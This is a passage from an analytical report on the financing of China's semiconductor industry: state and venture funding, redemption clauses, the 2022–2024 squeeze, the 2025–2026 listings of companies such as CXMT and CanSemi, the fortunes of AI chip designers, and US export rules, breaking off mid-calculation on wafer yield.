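OPPO could close Zeku just by deciding to stop paying for it. Most chip companies depend on several backers in turn, starting with venture capital funds, then local governments and national funds, and eventually the stock market. A company with a working product can still fail while waiting for the next backer.

### From founding to listing

A new chip designer spends much of its money on people. Chip design engineers in China earned over 500,000 yuan a year on average in 2024, according to Liang and Li's *China's semiconductor sector reels from 10,000 bankruptcies as hiring frenzy collapses*. At that rate, a team of 100 costs more than 50 million yuan a year, before software licences and test wafers. More than half of China's design companies have sales too low to pay 20 such engineers.

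Venture capital funds cover the difference. They buy a company's newly issued shares in a series of rounds and hope to sell them once the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. A fund usually has to pay back its own investors within about ten years, so its managers care when a company will list as well as whether it will.

Local governments also want factories, jobs and tax revenue. Huxiu's *1300亿，广东国资迎来超级回报* (2026) reports that Guangdong's state investors joined almost every funding round of CanSemi, a foundry in Guangzhou. One invested 500 million yuan as a founding shareholder, and a provincial fund led three rounds in a row, investing 2 billion yuan in total. Nearly 150 companies have since gathered around the foundry in the same development zone. Many cities invest through "guidance funds", whose managers must invest a certain amount in local companies. In January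 2025 the central government told officials to stop setting up such funds to lure companies from elsewhere. It also told them to tolerate some losses.

Hefei and Beijing paid for a large part of DRAM maker CXMT's factories. CXMT's listing announcement (2026) shows that the company owns only about 31% of the subsidiary for one major factory and 32% of the subsidiary for another. Investors that have agreed to vote with CXMT, mainly local state companies, control a further 42% of the first subsidiary and 44% of the second. These agreements let CXMT run factories that it could not have paid for alone.

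The biggest national investor is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It has raised money in three phases.

| Phase | Founded | Capital (yuan) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion | Mostly factories, including those of SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC |
| II | October 2019 | 204.2 billion | Factories again, including CXMT's, with more for equipment and materials |
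| III | May 2024 | 344 billion | Equipment, materials and other areas where export controls hurt most |

The fund's three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or just under $100 billion. The Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder in the third phase, and six big state banks supplied about a third of its capital. That phase is planned to last 15 years, compared with ten for each of the first two, which suits an industry where a factory can take that long to pay off. The fund normally buys minority stakes and may get board seats. Phase II owned 8.73% of CXMT before the company's listing and nominated two of its 11 directors. Most of the fund's money has gone to manufacturers, so it helps many designers only through the factories they use.

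Banks prefer to lend against buildings and machines, which foundries have but young chip design firms don't. Customers can help either kind of company by paying in advance or buying shares. Alibaba's cloud business owned almost 4% of CXMT before CXMT went public, and later bought about 200 million yuan of CanSemi's shares. Both suppliers make parts for data centres, though that isn't CanSemi's main business.

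### The squeeze of 2022–2024

Demand weakened first. The price of DRAM roughly halved between the first half of 2022 and early 2023, and CXMT wrote down its inventory by 11.5 billion yuan in 2023. It lost 16.3 billion yuan that year. TrendForce reports that car and industrial markets also grew less than expected in 2024, which hurt suppliers that had hoped those markets would offset weak phone and computer sales.

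Investment in Chinese chip projects fell by 22% in 2023, to 1.2 trillion yuan, according to figures from the research firm CINNO that Liang and Li cite. The total seems to include large factories as well as start-ups, so it doesn't show how much of the drop affected young chip-design firms. Their costs hardly fell. During the boom of 2021 and 2022, start-ups had doubled or tripled the pay of research staff, and offered up to six times as much for a few key jobs. In 2024 the average pay of digital and analog chip engineers was at most 8% lower than the year before. A company that had hired during the boom therefore still needed nearly as much money, but investors had become much more careful.

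Local governments had less money to give because their income from selling land fell after the property market slumped in 2021. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and investigations of other people connected with the fund followed. These investigations made approving a risky investment in a chip start-up look more dangerous for an official's career than it had a year earlier.

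Listing on the stock market then became much harder. On 27 August 2023 the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced that it would slow new listings to support share prices. In April 2024 the authorities raised several listing requirements and promised stricter checks. In 2024, 100 companies listed on the mainland, down from 313 in 2023 and more than 400 in 2022.

Many companies withdrew their applications, including the 23 chip companies that Hutcheson mentioned. A company might have withdrawn because its accounts would not pass an inspection. A sound company might also have withdrawn because it had narrowly missed a new threshold or because its bankers saw no point in waiting. Whatever the reason, the company's investors could not sell their shares when they had planned to.

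### How a share becomes a debt

An investor who buys ordinary shares has no right to get the money back, and loses it if the company fails. But many Chinese venture contracts include a redemption clause, which obliges the company, its founder or both to buy back the shares if the company misses a target, usually a stock listing by a certain date. State investors have a particular reason to want this clause, because the officials who manage their money may have to answer for a loss.

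Suppose a designer of AI chips raises 600 million yuan at the start of 2020. The contract gives it until the end of 2024 to list. If it misses the deadline, it has to return the investment with simple interest of 8% a year:

600 million × (1 + 0.08 × 5) = 840 million yuan

On the last day of 2024 the company has 100 million yuan in the bank. It collects 15 million a month from customers and spends 20 million, so its cash would last 20 months. Its position is weak but not hopeless, because the next version of its chip could bring in enough sales to cover its spending. The next day, with no change in its chips or customers, it faces a claim for more than eight times its cash.

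One investor, who put in 200 million yuan and is now owed 280 million, sues and asks the court to freeze the company's assets. Chinese courts can do this before ruling on the case, usually after the investor has put up security. The freeze covers the whole 100 million. Customers' payments may now go into an account the company can't use. The company misses a payroll and then a wafer order. Customers notice the missed order only months later, when deliveries stop, as some of Zhixin's deliveries did in 2026.

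The other investors might all do better by waiting for the new chip. But if one of them gets the company's assets frozen first, the rest may recover nothing, so each has a reason to sue early. Depositors face the same problem in a bank run. A new investor's money could stop the rush to sue, but few people want to invest in a company that may have to hand their money immediately to the old investors.

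The law gives the company some protection. Under guidance the Supreme People's Court issued in 2019, a redemption agreement with the company itself is generally valid, but the company must formally reduce its capital before it can pay. That procedure protects ordinary creditors, and an investor may lose the case if the company hasn't completed it. Investors therefore often make the founder liable as well. But a court can freeze a company's bank account for up to a year and renew the freeze, so the company may run out of money before it wins. Creditors and investors can also agree to extend the deadline, and many do, because they would recover even less if the company closed.

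Xiangdixian, a graphics chip designer in Chongqing, ran into a similar dispute in 2024 after a funding round fell through. There seems to be no public count of chip companies that closed for this reason. There could be quite a few, because five-year deadlines set in the boom years of 2019 to 2021 fell between 2024 and 2026, and the first of them came when listings were scarcest. If so, some designers failed because their deadlines came a year earlier than those of surviving rivals whose chips were no better.

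### The market reopens

In June 2025 the regulator made listing easier again for unprofitable technology companies. It created a separate tier for them on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It also began a pilot of "pre-review", in which the exchange examines a company's draft application privately, so that the company doesn't have to reveal its technology and finances before it is ready to list. CXMT was the first company to list through pre-review, according to Deloitte China, which assisted with the listing.

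ChiNext, a similar board in Shenzhen, followed with a reform in April 2026. An unprofitable company can now list there if it expects a market value of at least 5 billion yuan and had revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the previous year, as Tian Peng explains in *创业板半导体领域再添“精兵”* (2026).

| Company | What it makes | Listing | Money raised | Annual result before listing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
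| Moore Threads | AI and graphics chips | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | Loss of about 1.6 billion (2024) |
| MetaX | AI and graphics chips | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | Loss of about 1.4 billion (2024) |
| Biren | AI chips | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion | Loss of about 1.5 billion (2024) |
| Iluvatar CoreX | AI chips | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion | Loss of about 0.9 billion (2024) |
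| Enflame | AI chips | Shanghai, under review in April 2026 | – | – |
| CXMT | DRAM | Shanghai, 27 July 2026 | 57.9 billion yuan | Profit of 1.9 billion (2025), after losses of 7.1 billion (2024) and 16.3 billion (2023) |
| CanSemi | Analog and power chips for other companies | Shenzhen, 13 October 2026 | 6.2 billion yuan | Loss of 2.3 billion (2025) |

The dates and results for CXMT and CanSemi come from the companies' listing announcements. Enflame's status comes from its reply to the Shanghai exchange (2026), which had sent it questions in February. The figures for the other four designers are rounded from press coverage of their offerings, so they are less certain. The totals for CXMT and CanSemi leave out extra shares that their banks had an option to sell, which could have raised the totals to 66.6 billion yuan for CXMT and 7.1 billion yuan for CanSemi.

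Four loss-making designers of AI chips raised roughly 20 billion yuan within five weeks. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the threat reading, in which failures elsewhere in the industry frighten investors away from capable AI chip companies. Investors were so keen that Moore Threads' shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading. Ma Jihua, an industry observer quoted in *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025*, a January 2026 article in the state-run Global Times, called the period "a prime window for IPOs".

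The table includes only designers that lasted until the market reopened. A company that ran out of money in 2024 can't appear in it, however good its chip was. The listings show that capable designers could raise money in late 2025, but they are little evidence of whether those designers could have done so 18 months earlier.

CXMT raised almost three times as much as the four designers combined. It had planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on the projects in its application and received nearly twice that after fees. DRAM prices had soared by the time it listed. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) gives CXMT's revenue as 50.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 61.8 billion in all of 2025. CXMT warned investors that large price rises could not continue and that its growth in the first half of the year might not last.

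In 2023 CXMT was seven years old, was losing 16.3 billion yuan a year, and could easily have been mistaken for a failure. Few venture funds could have covered such losses, and a redemption clause with a five-year deadline might have put the company out of business at the bottom of the market. State investors could wait, and they have since made large gains on paper. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) reports that CXMT's shares rose by more than 470% on the first day of trading, which valued the company at 3.3 trillion yuan and gave the Hefei government an estimated profit of 1.16 trillion. At that price the Big Fund's stake was worth about 259 billion yuan, more than the total capital of the fund's second phase.

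Hefei and the Big Fund can't spend those gains yet because they have to hold their shares for three years. Investors could trade less than 7% of CXMT's shares on the first day, so the price mostly reflects demand for a small number of shares. The listing may even have made it harder for other companies to raise money for a while. According to Caixin, it drew money out of the rest of the market and triggered a sell-off in chip shares.

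### A full factory that loses money

CanSemi's listing shows that new capital does not prove a chip company is healthy. Its factories use 55 to 180 nanometre processes, which are far too coarse for AI processors. It mainly makes analog and power chips, though it also makes silicon photonics wafers, which are used in the optical links between servers.

CanSemi has plenty of customers. In 2025 it used 96% of its capacity, and its revenue grew by more than half to 2.58 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Securities News's *粤芯半导体登陆A股 创业板迎来首家晶圆制造企业* (2026). But its gross margins were negative, Sherri Wang reports in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (2026). On average, CanSemi sold its wafers for less than they cost to make, even before paying for research and administration.

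CanSemi's machines cost a great deal compared with what its wafers sell for. In 2024 depreciation on the machines, the yearly charge that spreads their price over their working life, came to 1.70 billion yuan, according to the company's listing announcement (2026), while its entire revenue was 1.68 billion. A half-empty foundry often loses money because it spreads the cost of its machines over too few wafers, and more orders can solve that problem, but CanSemi was already nearly full.

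Depreciation also explains why CanSemi could lose 2.35 billion yuan in 2025 while its operations brought in 621 million yuan more cash than they used. It had bought most of its machines earlier, so the depreciation charge used no cash that year. The machines still had to be paid for, and Caijing's *创业板迎来首家晶圆制造企业，粤芯半导体上市首日涨超223%* (2026) shows that CanSemi's debts rose from 63% of its assets at the end of 2023 to 84% two years later. Its annual research spending fell from 605 million to 422 million yuan over the same period, although it needs new processes to get better prices.

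CanSemi originally wanted 7.5 billion yuan from its listing. Huanqiu's *粤芯半导体创业板IPO过会,拟募集资金75亿元* (2026) breaks this down into 3.5 billion for a production line, 2.5 billion for research and 1.5 billion for working capital. CanSemi raised about 6.2 billion, or up to 7.08 billion with the extra shares. Selling new shares improves a company's accounts at once, even if its business hasn't improved. If a company with 100 yuan of assets and 84 yuan of debt sells 30 yuan of new shares, its debt falls from 84% of its assets to 65%, but it may still lose money on every wafer. For the next few years it can pay its bills and buy machines, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is on the way to a profit or just using up the new money.

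CanSemi expects to make a profit in 2029 at the earliest. Its second reply to the Shenzhen exchange (2026) forecasts revenue of 3.55 billion yuan in 2026, 9.28 billion in 2028 and 12.47 billion in 2029. Its next factory is due to start production in 2029, and its two existing ones will be able to make at most 80,000 wafers a month. In 2025 CanSemi's revenue was about 4,200 yuan per wafer of capacity. To reach the 2028 forecast with two factories, it would need about 9,700 yuan, more than double. Better products and the current chip boom could raise prices a lot, but that is a very large increase for a company whose customers can also go to SMIC or Hua Hong.

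In the first half of 2026, CanSemi's revenue rose by about 720 million yuan from a year earlier and its loss shrank by about 150 million, so each extra yuan of sales reduced the loss by only about a fifth of a yuan. At that rate, CanSemi would need yearly revenue of nearly 14 billion yuan to break even, slightly more than it forecasts for 2029. Margins should improve as old machines become fully depreciated, though the new factory will add depreciation. Caijing reports that CanSemi has warned it may not make a profit until 2031 or later if revenue, margins or government subsidies fall short.

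Investors seemed untroubled by this. CanSemi's shares rose 223% on their first day of trading, valuing the company at 112 billion yuan, or 43 times its 2025 revenue. As with CXMT, only a small part of the company, about 8%, was available to trade.

### Capable firms and favoured firms

CanSemi has obvious political support. It told the exchange that subsidies would probably continue, partly because several provincial and city policy documents name its factory as a priority. State investors also helped set its valuation of 25.3 billion yuan in the last funding round before the listing, and CanSemi used that valuation as evidence that it met the 5-billion-yuan threshold. In principle, state funds could get a weak company onto the stock market by paying a high price for its shares. This probably made no difference for CanSemi, because its valuation was so far above the threshold, but it could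 matter for a smaller company.

Besides receiving support, CanSemi has had more than 200 customers, including eight of China's ten largest listed analog chip companies, and some companies from the industry bought shares in its offering. CXMT is an even clearer case of a company with both strong backing and a product that customers want. Finance researcher Dong Shaopeng, quoted in Global Times, described CXMT's successful application as the combined result of policy, industrial effort and support from the financial system, which seems about right.

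Manufacturers nearly always need political backing. Few private investors could have covered CXMT's losses, and a foundry with CanSemi's debts would struggle to find another lender if its provincial government withdrew support. Branstetter and colleagues found that subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, so officials may be backing the wrong factories, though the finding doesn't show that CXMT and CanSemi were bad choices. Designers need much less money, and the listings of 2025 and 2026 suggest that those with a working AI chip can now raise it. It is less clear whether an equally good designer without influential shareholders would have survived the squeeze.

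A fair test of whether chip firms get money because of their state connections would start with all the AI chip designers that had a working chip in 2022, including those that later closed. It would compare companies with similar products and sales, and check whether those with state shareholders were more likely to get another funding round or an extension of a listing deadline. If they were, and their chips later sold no better than the others', they got the money because of their connections. If customers kept buying their chips without pressure from the government, the state investors may have chosen good companies.

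For listed companies, the most useful figure is gross margin after depreciation and excluding subsidies. CanSemi's margin on this measure should turn positive well before 2029 if its plan is working. If it needs another large share sale before that happens, the 2026 listing will have only postponed its funding problem.

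## Which AI chip designers failed and which survived

Xiangdixian, a chip designer in Chongqing, is the best-known casualty among China's would-be rivals to Nvidia. It ran out of money in August 2024, when stock listings were scarce, and dismissed about 400 people, but it was still in business in November 2026. It mainly sells chips for office computers and workstations, so its crisis reduced China's supply of AI chips little, if at all. The companies that do sell AI chips to data centres have also had troubles, the worst of which began when foreign factories stopped taking their orders.

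### Xiangdixian

Tang Zhimin, who had run the processor company Hygon, founded Xiangdixian in September 2020. The company raised 2.5 billion yuan, according to Pandaily's *“Chinese Nvidia” Xiangdixian Responds to Dissolution Rumors* (2024). It designed graphics processors (GPUs), which draw images on a screen. Nvidia's AI chips descend from GPUs because drawing images needs the same kind of parallel arithmetic as AI, so Chinese media called Xiangdixian "China's Nvidia".

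Chen Jing, a research director at an imaging company, compared Xiangdixian's first chip, the Tianjun 1 of 2022, with a mid-range Nvidia graphics card from 2019 that used the same 12-nanometre node. The Tianjun 1 could do 16 trillion AI operations a second, and the Nvidia card almost 52 trillion. The Tianjun 2 of 2023 was a cheaper chip with half as many computing cores. In 2024 Xiangdixian was selling two graphics cards for desktop computers and one for workstations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU-maker XCT, once valued at $2.1B*.

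In 2023 Xiangdixian looked for new investors at a valuation of 12 billion yuan and found none, even after lowering it to 8 billion. The widely reported valuation of 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) dates from 2024, when Chongqing recognised the company as a "unicorn", a private company worth over $1 billion.

Xiangdixian had promised its existing shareholders that it would raise more than 500 million yuan in its next round. When it failed to do so, a state-owned fund set up by China Merchants Group and the Wuxi government sued on 23 August 2024, Asia Times reports. The defendants were three Xiangdixian shareholders that Tang controlled, rather than Xiangdixian itself. Tang reportedly told staff a week later that Xiangdixian's bank account was frozen. The freeze may have resulted from an earlier claim by Capitalonline, a cloud provider seeking 18.8 million yuan in unpaid bills. A Chongqing court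 had frozen 8 million yuan of Xiangdixian's assets on 1 August.

In April Xiangdixian dismissed dozens of new graduates, and in May it capped salaries at 20,000 yuan a month. By the end of August it had reportedly paid no wages for two months. On 30 August managers told staff that the company was ending more than 400 contracts, and employees wrote online that it was dissolving. In a statement, Xiangdixian said that it had not begun dissolution or liquidation. It said it was cutting staff to save money, would keep its core research team and was talking to investors.

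The denial was accurate. In December 2024 Xiangdixian announced that it had completed a new funding round, according to a news item on DoNews' *国产GPU* page. A promotional article on the trade site CBINews in November 2026 said the company had three generations of chips in mass production and deliveries in the hundreds of thousands, but Asia Times had written in 2024 that the first two generations never reached mass production. Most of the deliveries may have come after the new funding, but the delivery figure is the company's own.

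Xiangdixian's Tianjun 3 goes into office computers at government agencies and banks, engineering workstations and video-editing machines. It can run a small language model on a desktop computer, but the company plans to add dedicated AI circuits only in the next generation. Xiangdixian was the most famous chip failure of 2024, but it was never removed from the company register, so it should not be among that year's 14,648 closures.

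Chen blames strategy more than finance. He argues that Xiangdixian stayed in desktop graphics while demand moved to data centres, neglected the software that makes a GPU useful, and would have struggled even without its promise to shareholders. His criticism of the products is convincing, but the company found new funding within four months and kept selling much the same kind of chip, so the funding deadline probably mattered more than he suggests.

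### Biren loses its factory

Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, unveiled a powerful data-centre chip, the BR100, in August 2022 and planned to have TSMC make it at 7 nanometres. Two months later the United States restricted chips above certain performance limits, and TSMC stopped production for Biren. According to press reports that autumn, Biren cut about a third of its staff. In October 2023 the United States added Biren, Moore Threads, another GPU designer, and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries then needed a US licence to supply them with chips.

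Biren had almost no sales at the time, so its customers lost little. Its revenue was about 0.5 million yuan in 2022, 62 million in 2023, 337 million in 2024 and 1.03 billion in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Shanghai Biren Technology Revenue* (2026). Nearly all of the 2025 revenue came in the second half of the year. Biren says that it has bought nothing covered by US export rules since the US added it to the Entity List, and that it has replaced those supplies with Chinese ones or its own designs.

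Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives first-half revenue of 1,235.5 million yuan, up from 58.9 million a year earlier. Headlines reported this increase of almost 2,000%, but the growth of about 27% over the previous six months is a better guide to how fast Biren is growing now. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 42.7%. Biren spent 804 million yuan on research and lost 377 million.

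Biren's loss was 76% smaller than a year earlier, but most of that improvement came from accounting. Its investors had redemption rights, which can turn a start-up's shares into debts. In the first half of 2025, the rising value of those rights added 1.01 billion yuan to the company's reported loss. Excluding that and a few other items, the loss fell by 39%.

Biren valued these redemption liabilities at 28.5 billion yuan in its accounts at the end of 2025, when it had 2.8 billion yuan in cash and similar assets. The accounting value may be much higher than what investors could have claimed in court, but Biren could not have paid even a small part of it and stayed in business. The redemption rights ended when Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. Its shareholders had waited for the listing, while Xiangdixian's went to court after the company failed to raise a 500 million yuan funding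 round.

Biren has since used its money to secure production. Its advance payments for supplies and services more than tripled in six months, to 1.53 billion yuan. They rose by almost 1.1 billion yuan, about three times its loss for the period. A designer without spare cash can't do this. Zhixin's customers found that it couldn't pay for its next batch of car chips.

On 8 July 2026 Biren sold 153 million new shares at HK$46 each, raising about HK$7.04 billion. By 25 November the share price had fallen to HK$13.04, below the listing price of HK$19.60. At HK$13.04, the same shares would have raised about HK$2 billion. According to market rumours, Biren's next chip, the BR20X, had fallen short and might need a new test run at the factory, but Biren said early tests showed performance equal to Nvidia's H200.

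### Foreign factories close to the rest

Designers not on the Entity List could still order advanced chips abroad if the chips stayed below the US performance limits. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out the checks that foundries and packaging firms had to make. Either the foundry or an approved packaging firm could clear a chip by confirming that it had few enough transistors.

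The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power also removed both of those routes. For chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, only a declaration from a designer the bureau has approved now counts (Wei Zhongyuan, *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫*, 2026). Foundries may no longer rely on customers' specifications (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, 2026). Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies through other design firms, which shows why Washington distrusts customers' declarations.

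TSMC responded by halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtain licences. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also paused some shipments, according to a Financial Times report that Park summarises in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). The number of chips affected is unknown.

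The earlier sanctions partly protect the companies they hit. Miao Tianyi, an investor quoted in Caijing's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), says Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads now make their main products largely on Chinese production lines. MetaX chose a Chinese 12-nanometre line early on. Iluvatar and Enflame were not on the Entity List and had kept TSMC as an option for their most advanced chips, so they have the most to lose.

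Investors sold shares in all of them anyway. On 25 November Biren's shares fell by 25%, Iluvatar's by 19% and Enflame's by 8%, so the falls had little to do with Miao's ranking. One broker told Caijing that investors were pricing in the worst case, and CITIC Securities doubted how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. If Washington does enforce it, China could get fewer AI chips in 2027 even if no designer closes. The designers that used TSMC or Samsung would have to wait for capacity at Chinese foundries, which serve their biggest customers first.

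### The survivors' finances

The table gives the latest figures available for each designer, with Biren included for comparison. The figures are from dates too far apart to rank the designers. The Hygon and Enflame figures in particular predate most of the current boom.

| Designer | Revenue (yuan) | Profit or loss (yuan) | Main customers | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | No separate figure | No separate figure | Internet companies, telecom operators, state-backed data centres | Huawei's employees |
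| Cambricon | 2.9 billion (first half of 2025) | Profit of 1.03 billion (first half of 2025) | Internet companies | Listed; its founder is the largest shareholder |
| Hygon | 9.2 billion (2024), mostly from ordinary processors | Profit of 1.9 billion (2024) | Server makers | Listed; Sugon is the largest shareholder |
| T-Head | No separate figure | No separate figure | Alibaba's cloud business | Alibaba |
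| Kunlunxin | No recent figure | No recent figure | Baidu | Baidu has control |
| Moore Threads | 1.74 billion (first half of 2026) | Small loss (first half of 2026) | AI data centres | Listed |
| MetaX | 0.56 billion (first quarter of 2026) | Loss of about 1.4 billion (2024) | Server makers and data centres | Listed |
| Enflame | About 0.7 billion (2024) | Loss of about 1.5 billion (2024) | Tencent | Listed; Tencent is a large shareholder |
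| Iluvatar | 1.03 billion (2025) | Underlying loss of 0.59–0.73 billion (first half of 2026) | Data centres and other businesses | Listed |
| Biren | 1.24 billion (first half of 2026) | Loss of 0.38 billion (first half of 2026) | Internet companies, telecom operators, data centres | Listed |

*China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) reports that Cambricon made a large profit. The company had lost 533 million yuan in the same period of 2024.

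Moore Threads is close to breaking even. Chi (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* that the company's first-half revenue exceeded its total for 2025 and its net loss shrank by 96%. It had lost about 1 billion yuan in 2025. But its gross margin fell from 69% in the first half of 2025 to 57% in the first half of 2026, according to Chi's figures. Customers are buying more chips for inference (running finished AI models), which have lower margins than training chips. Iluvatar's gross margin was 64.5% on training chips and 35.6% on inference chips, according to Wei Zhongyuan.

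Iluvatar expected a profit for the first half of 2026, but only because of a gain on its shares in another company. The table shows its underlying loss, which Bamboo Works calculated by excluding that gain. MetaX's first-quarter revenue was 75% higher than a year earlier, and it had begun selling its new C600 chip in volume, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

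Most of these companies don't regularly publish how many AI chips they ship. The research firm IDC, cited by Wei Zhongyuan, puts total shipments in China at 2.008 million cards in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 34% of them, and other companies, mostly Chinese, supplied the remaining 1.3 million or so.

The newer designers are very small compared with the market. Chinese customers bought 378 billion yuan of AI accelerator cards in 2025, according to a consultancy's estimate in Enflame's reply to the Shanghai exchange. Moore Threads, Biren and Iluvatar had combined revenue of less than 3.6 billion yuan that year, under 1% of that amount. If all three had closed, their customers would have been affected, but the national total would hardly have changed.

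### Why some lasted

Moore Threads is the best comparison with Xiangdixian. Both companies started in 2020, licensed designs from the British firm Imagination and sold desktop graphics cards. Moore Threads also built AI chips and joined them into large clusters for data centres, and it attributes its recent growth to them. Before its crisis, Xiangdixian's only visible move towards data-centre products was a server card it showed at a conference in 2024.

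Several survivors also have a customer they can count on. Chen points out that listed companies that build data centres have invested in many of the leading start-ups and also buy their chips. Alibaba and Baidu do this for the design businesses they own, and Tencent does it for Enflame. Such a customer pays for the slow work of adapting software to a new chip, which an outside buyer might abandon after a few weeks of errors. But TMTPost's *「GPU四小龙」齐聚科创板，最后登陆的燧原成色如何？* identifies Enflame's dependence on one large customer as a continuing weakness.

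Lucky timing also helped. TMTPost's *Sunrise Raises $139 Million in Pre-A Round* describes a designer that came out of the AI company SenseTime. Sunrise had revenue of only $33,520 in 2024, but in 2025 it raised more than the 500 million yuan (about $70 million) that Xiangdixian had failed to raise a year earlier. Sunrise may have had better technology, but Xiangdixian already had chips on sale and would probably have had less trouble raising money in 2025.

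The evidence therefore suggests that a designer needed a data-centre chip or a patient backer, and preferably both, to survive. It doesn't show that only the best designers survived. With one well-documented crisis and a handful of survivors, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Small AI chip start-ups may also have closed without attracting attention.

### If one designer disappears

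Suppose a designer that supplies 5% of China's domestic AI computing power goes bankrupt. The loss depends on how many of its wafers its rivals can use, and on how much computing power they get from each one:

loss = 5% × (1 − share of wafers reused × rivals' output per wafer)

Rivals' output is relative to the bankrupt company's, so 1 means that their chips are equally good.

| Situation | Wafers reused | Rivals' output per wafer | Loss of national output |
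|---|---|---|---|
| Factories are the limit; rivals' chips are equally good | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Factories are the limit; rivals' chips are 20% worse | 100% | 0.8 | 1% |
| The same, with a tenth of the wafers lost in the changeover | 90% | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Designs are the limit; no rival has a suitable chip | 0 | – | 5% |

In the first three cases, a rival is already waiting to use the bankrupt company's foundry capacity, and national output would even rise if the rival's chips were better. In the last case, the foundry has spare capacity, but no other company has a chip customers can use, so the whole 5% is lost until a rival finishes a new design or the customers adapt their software to an existing one.

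About 1.3 million non-Nvidia cards shipped in half a year, so 5% is roughly 66,000 cards. If all cards were equally powerful, a 1.4% loss would be about 18,500 cards.

China currently looks much closer to the first three cases. Miao told Caijing that advanced capacity goes to leading customers first and that smaller designers face long queues, so a bankrupt designer's wafers would sell quickly. Its customers might still have a difficult year, because they would own thousands of cards that no longer got new software and would have to move their work to a different system. The calculation leaves out this disruption because it doesn't reduce the number of new chips.

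A designer that uses a foreign foundry is an exception. If TSMC makes chips for one approved Chinese company and that company closes, its unapproved rivals can't take over the orders. China would lose the whole 5% even though its own factories were full. China would therefore lose the most if such companies failed, and the November rule has just put them under the greatest pressure.

Rivals would also find it much easier to replace a small designer's output than a big one's. To make up for the loss of a company with 5% of output, the others together would have to produce about 5% more, compared with 150% more for a company with 60%.

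### Depending on Huawei

*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) projects that Huawei will have roughly 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. This probably isn't a share of the whole market, because TrendForce expects all Chinese chip suppliers together to have 56% of the AI server market in 2026, with another 23% for chips that internet companies design themselves, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). If Huawei has 60% of that combined 79%, it has 47% of the whole market, which leaves only about 9% for Cambricon, Hygon and the other independent suppliers. The two forecasts may measure different things, but in both, Huawei is far bigger than the companies whose share prices get the headlines.

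Huawei is very unlikely to go bankrupt, so the main risk it poses to China's supply of AI chips is a bad product. A serious flaw in one new Ascend chip could harm that supply more than the bankruptcies of Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar combined. Foundries would have spare wafers if Huawei cut its orders, but smaller designers could not quickly support several times as many customers. The failure of a small designer adds to this risk because its foundry capacity may well go to Huawei, making China more dependent on Huawei's chips.

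Huawei's biggest customers also have a commercial reason to worry, because its cloud business competes with those of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Some of them are designing their own chips. Li (2026) says in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* that the country's leading AI model developers are moving further into chip design, partly because Huawei's chips have capacity and software problems. TrendForce expects the internet companies' own chips to grow from 20% of the AI server market in 2025 to 23% in 2026.

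These chips do reduce dependence on Huawei's designs and software. If Huawei's Ascend chips are late, Alibaba can run more of its work on its own T-Head chips. A company that develops its own AI models can also tailor a chip to them, and it doesn't have to persuade outside programmers to use the chip.

They do much less for production. Samsung's Chinese customers include Baidu's Kunlunxin and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to the Financial Times report. Before November 2026, chips from Samsung added to what Chinese foundries could make. If those orders now have to move to China, the AI developers will compete with Huawei and other designers for the same wafers, so China would have more designs to choose from without having more chips.

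The independent designers could lose customers as well as wafer supply. Internet companies bought 53% of China's AI accelerator cards by value in 2025, and Enflame said in its reply to the exchange that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent dominate this demand. As these companies buy more of their own chips, less demand is left for independent designers such as MetaX and Iluvatar, and some of them may fail as a result.

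## What limits the number of AI chips China can make

An AI chip designer that fails frees its wafers and memory for its rivals, so how many chips China makes afterwards depends on which input runs out first: working processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or room on a packaging line. Some finished packages also fail their last test, which the packaging yield allows for:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the factories can assemble)

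### From wafers to chips

The processor die in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 106 such dies, but it is round, so the edge cuts some of them off. A standard formula, with *d* for the wafer's diameter and *A* for the die's area, allows for this:

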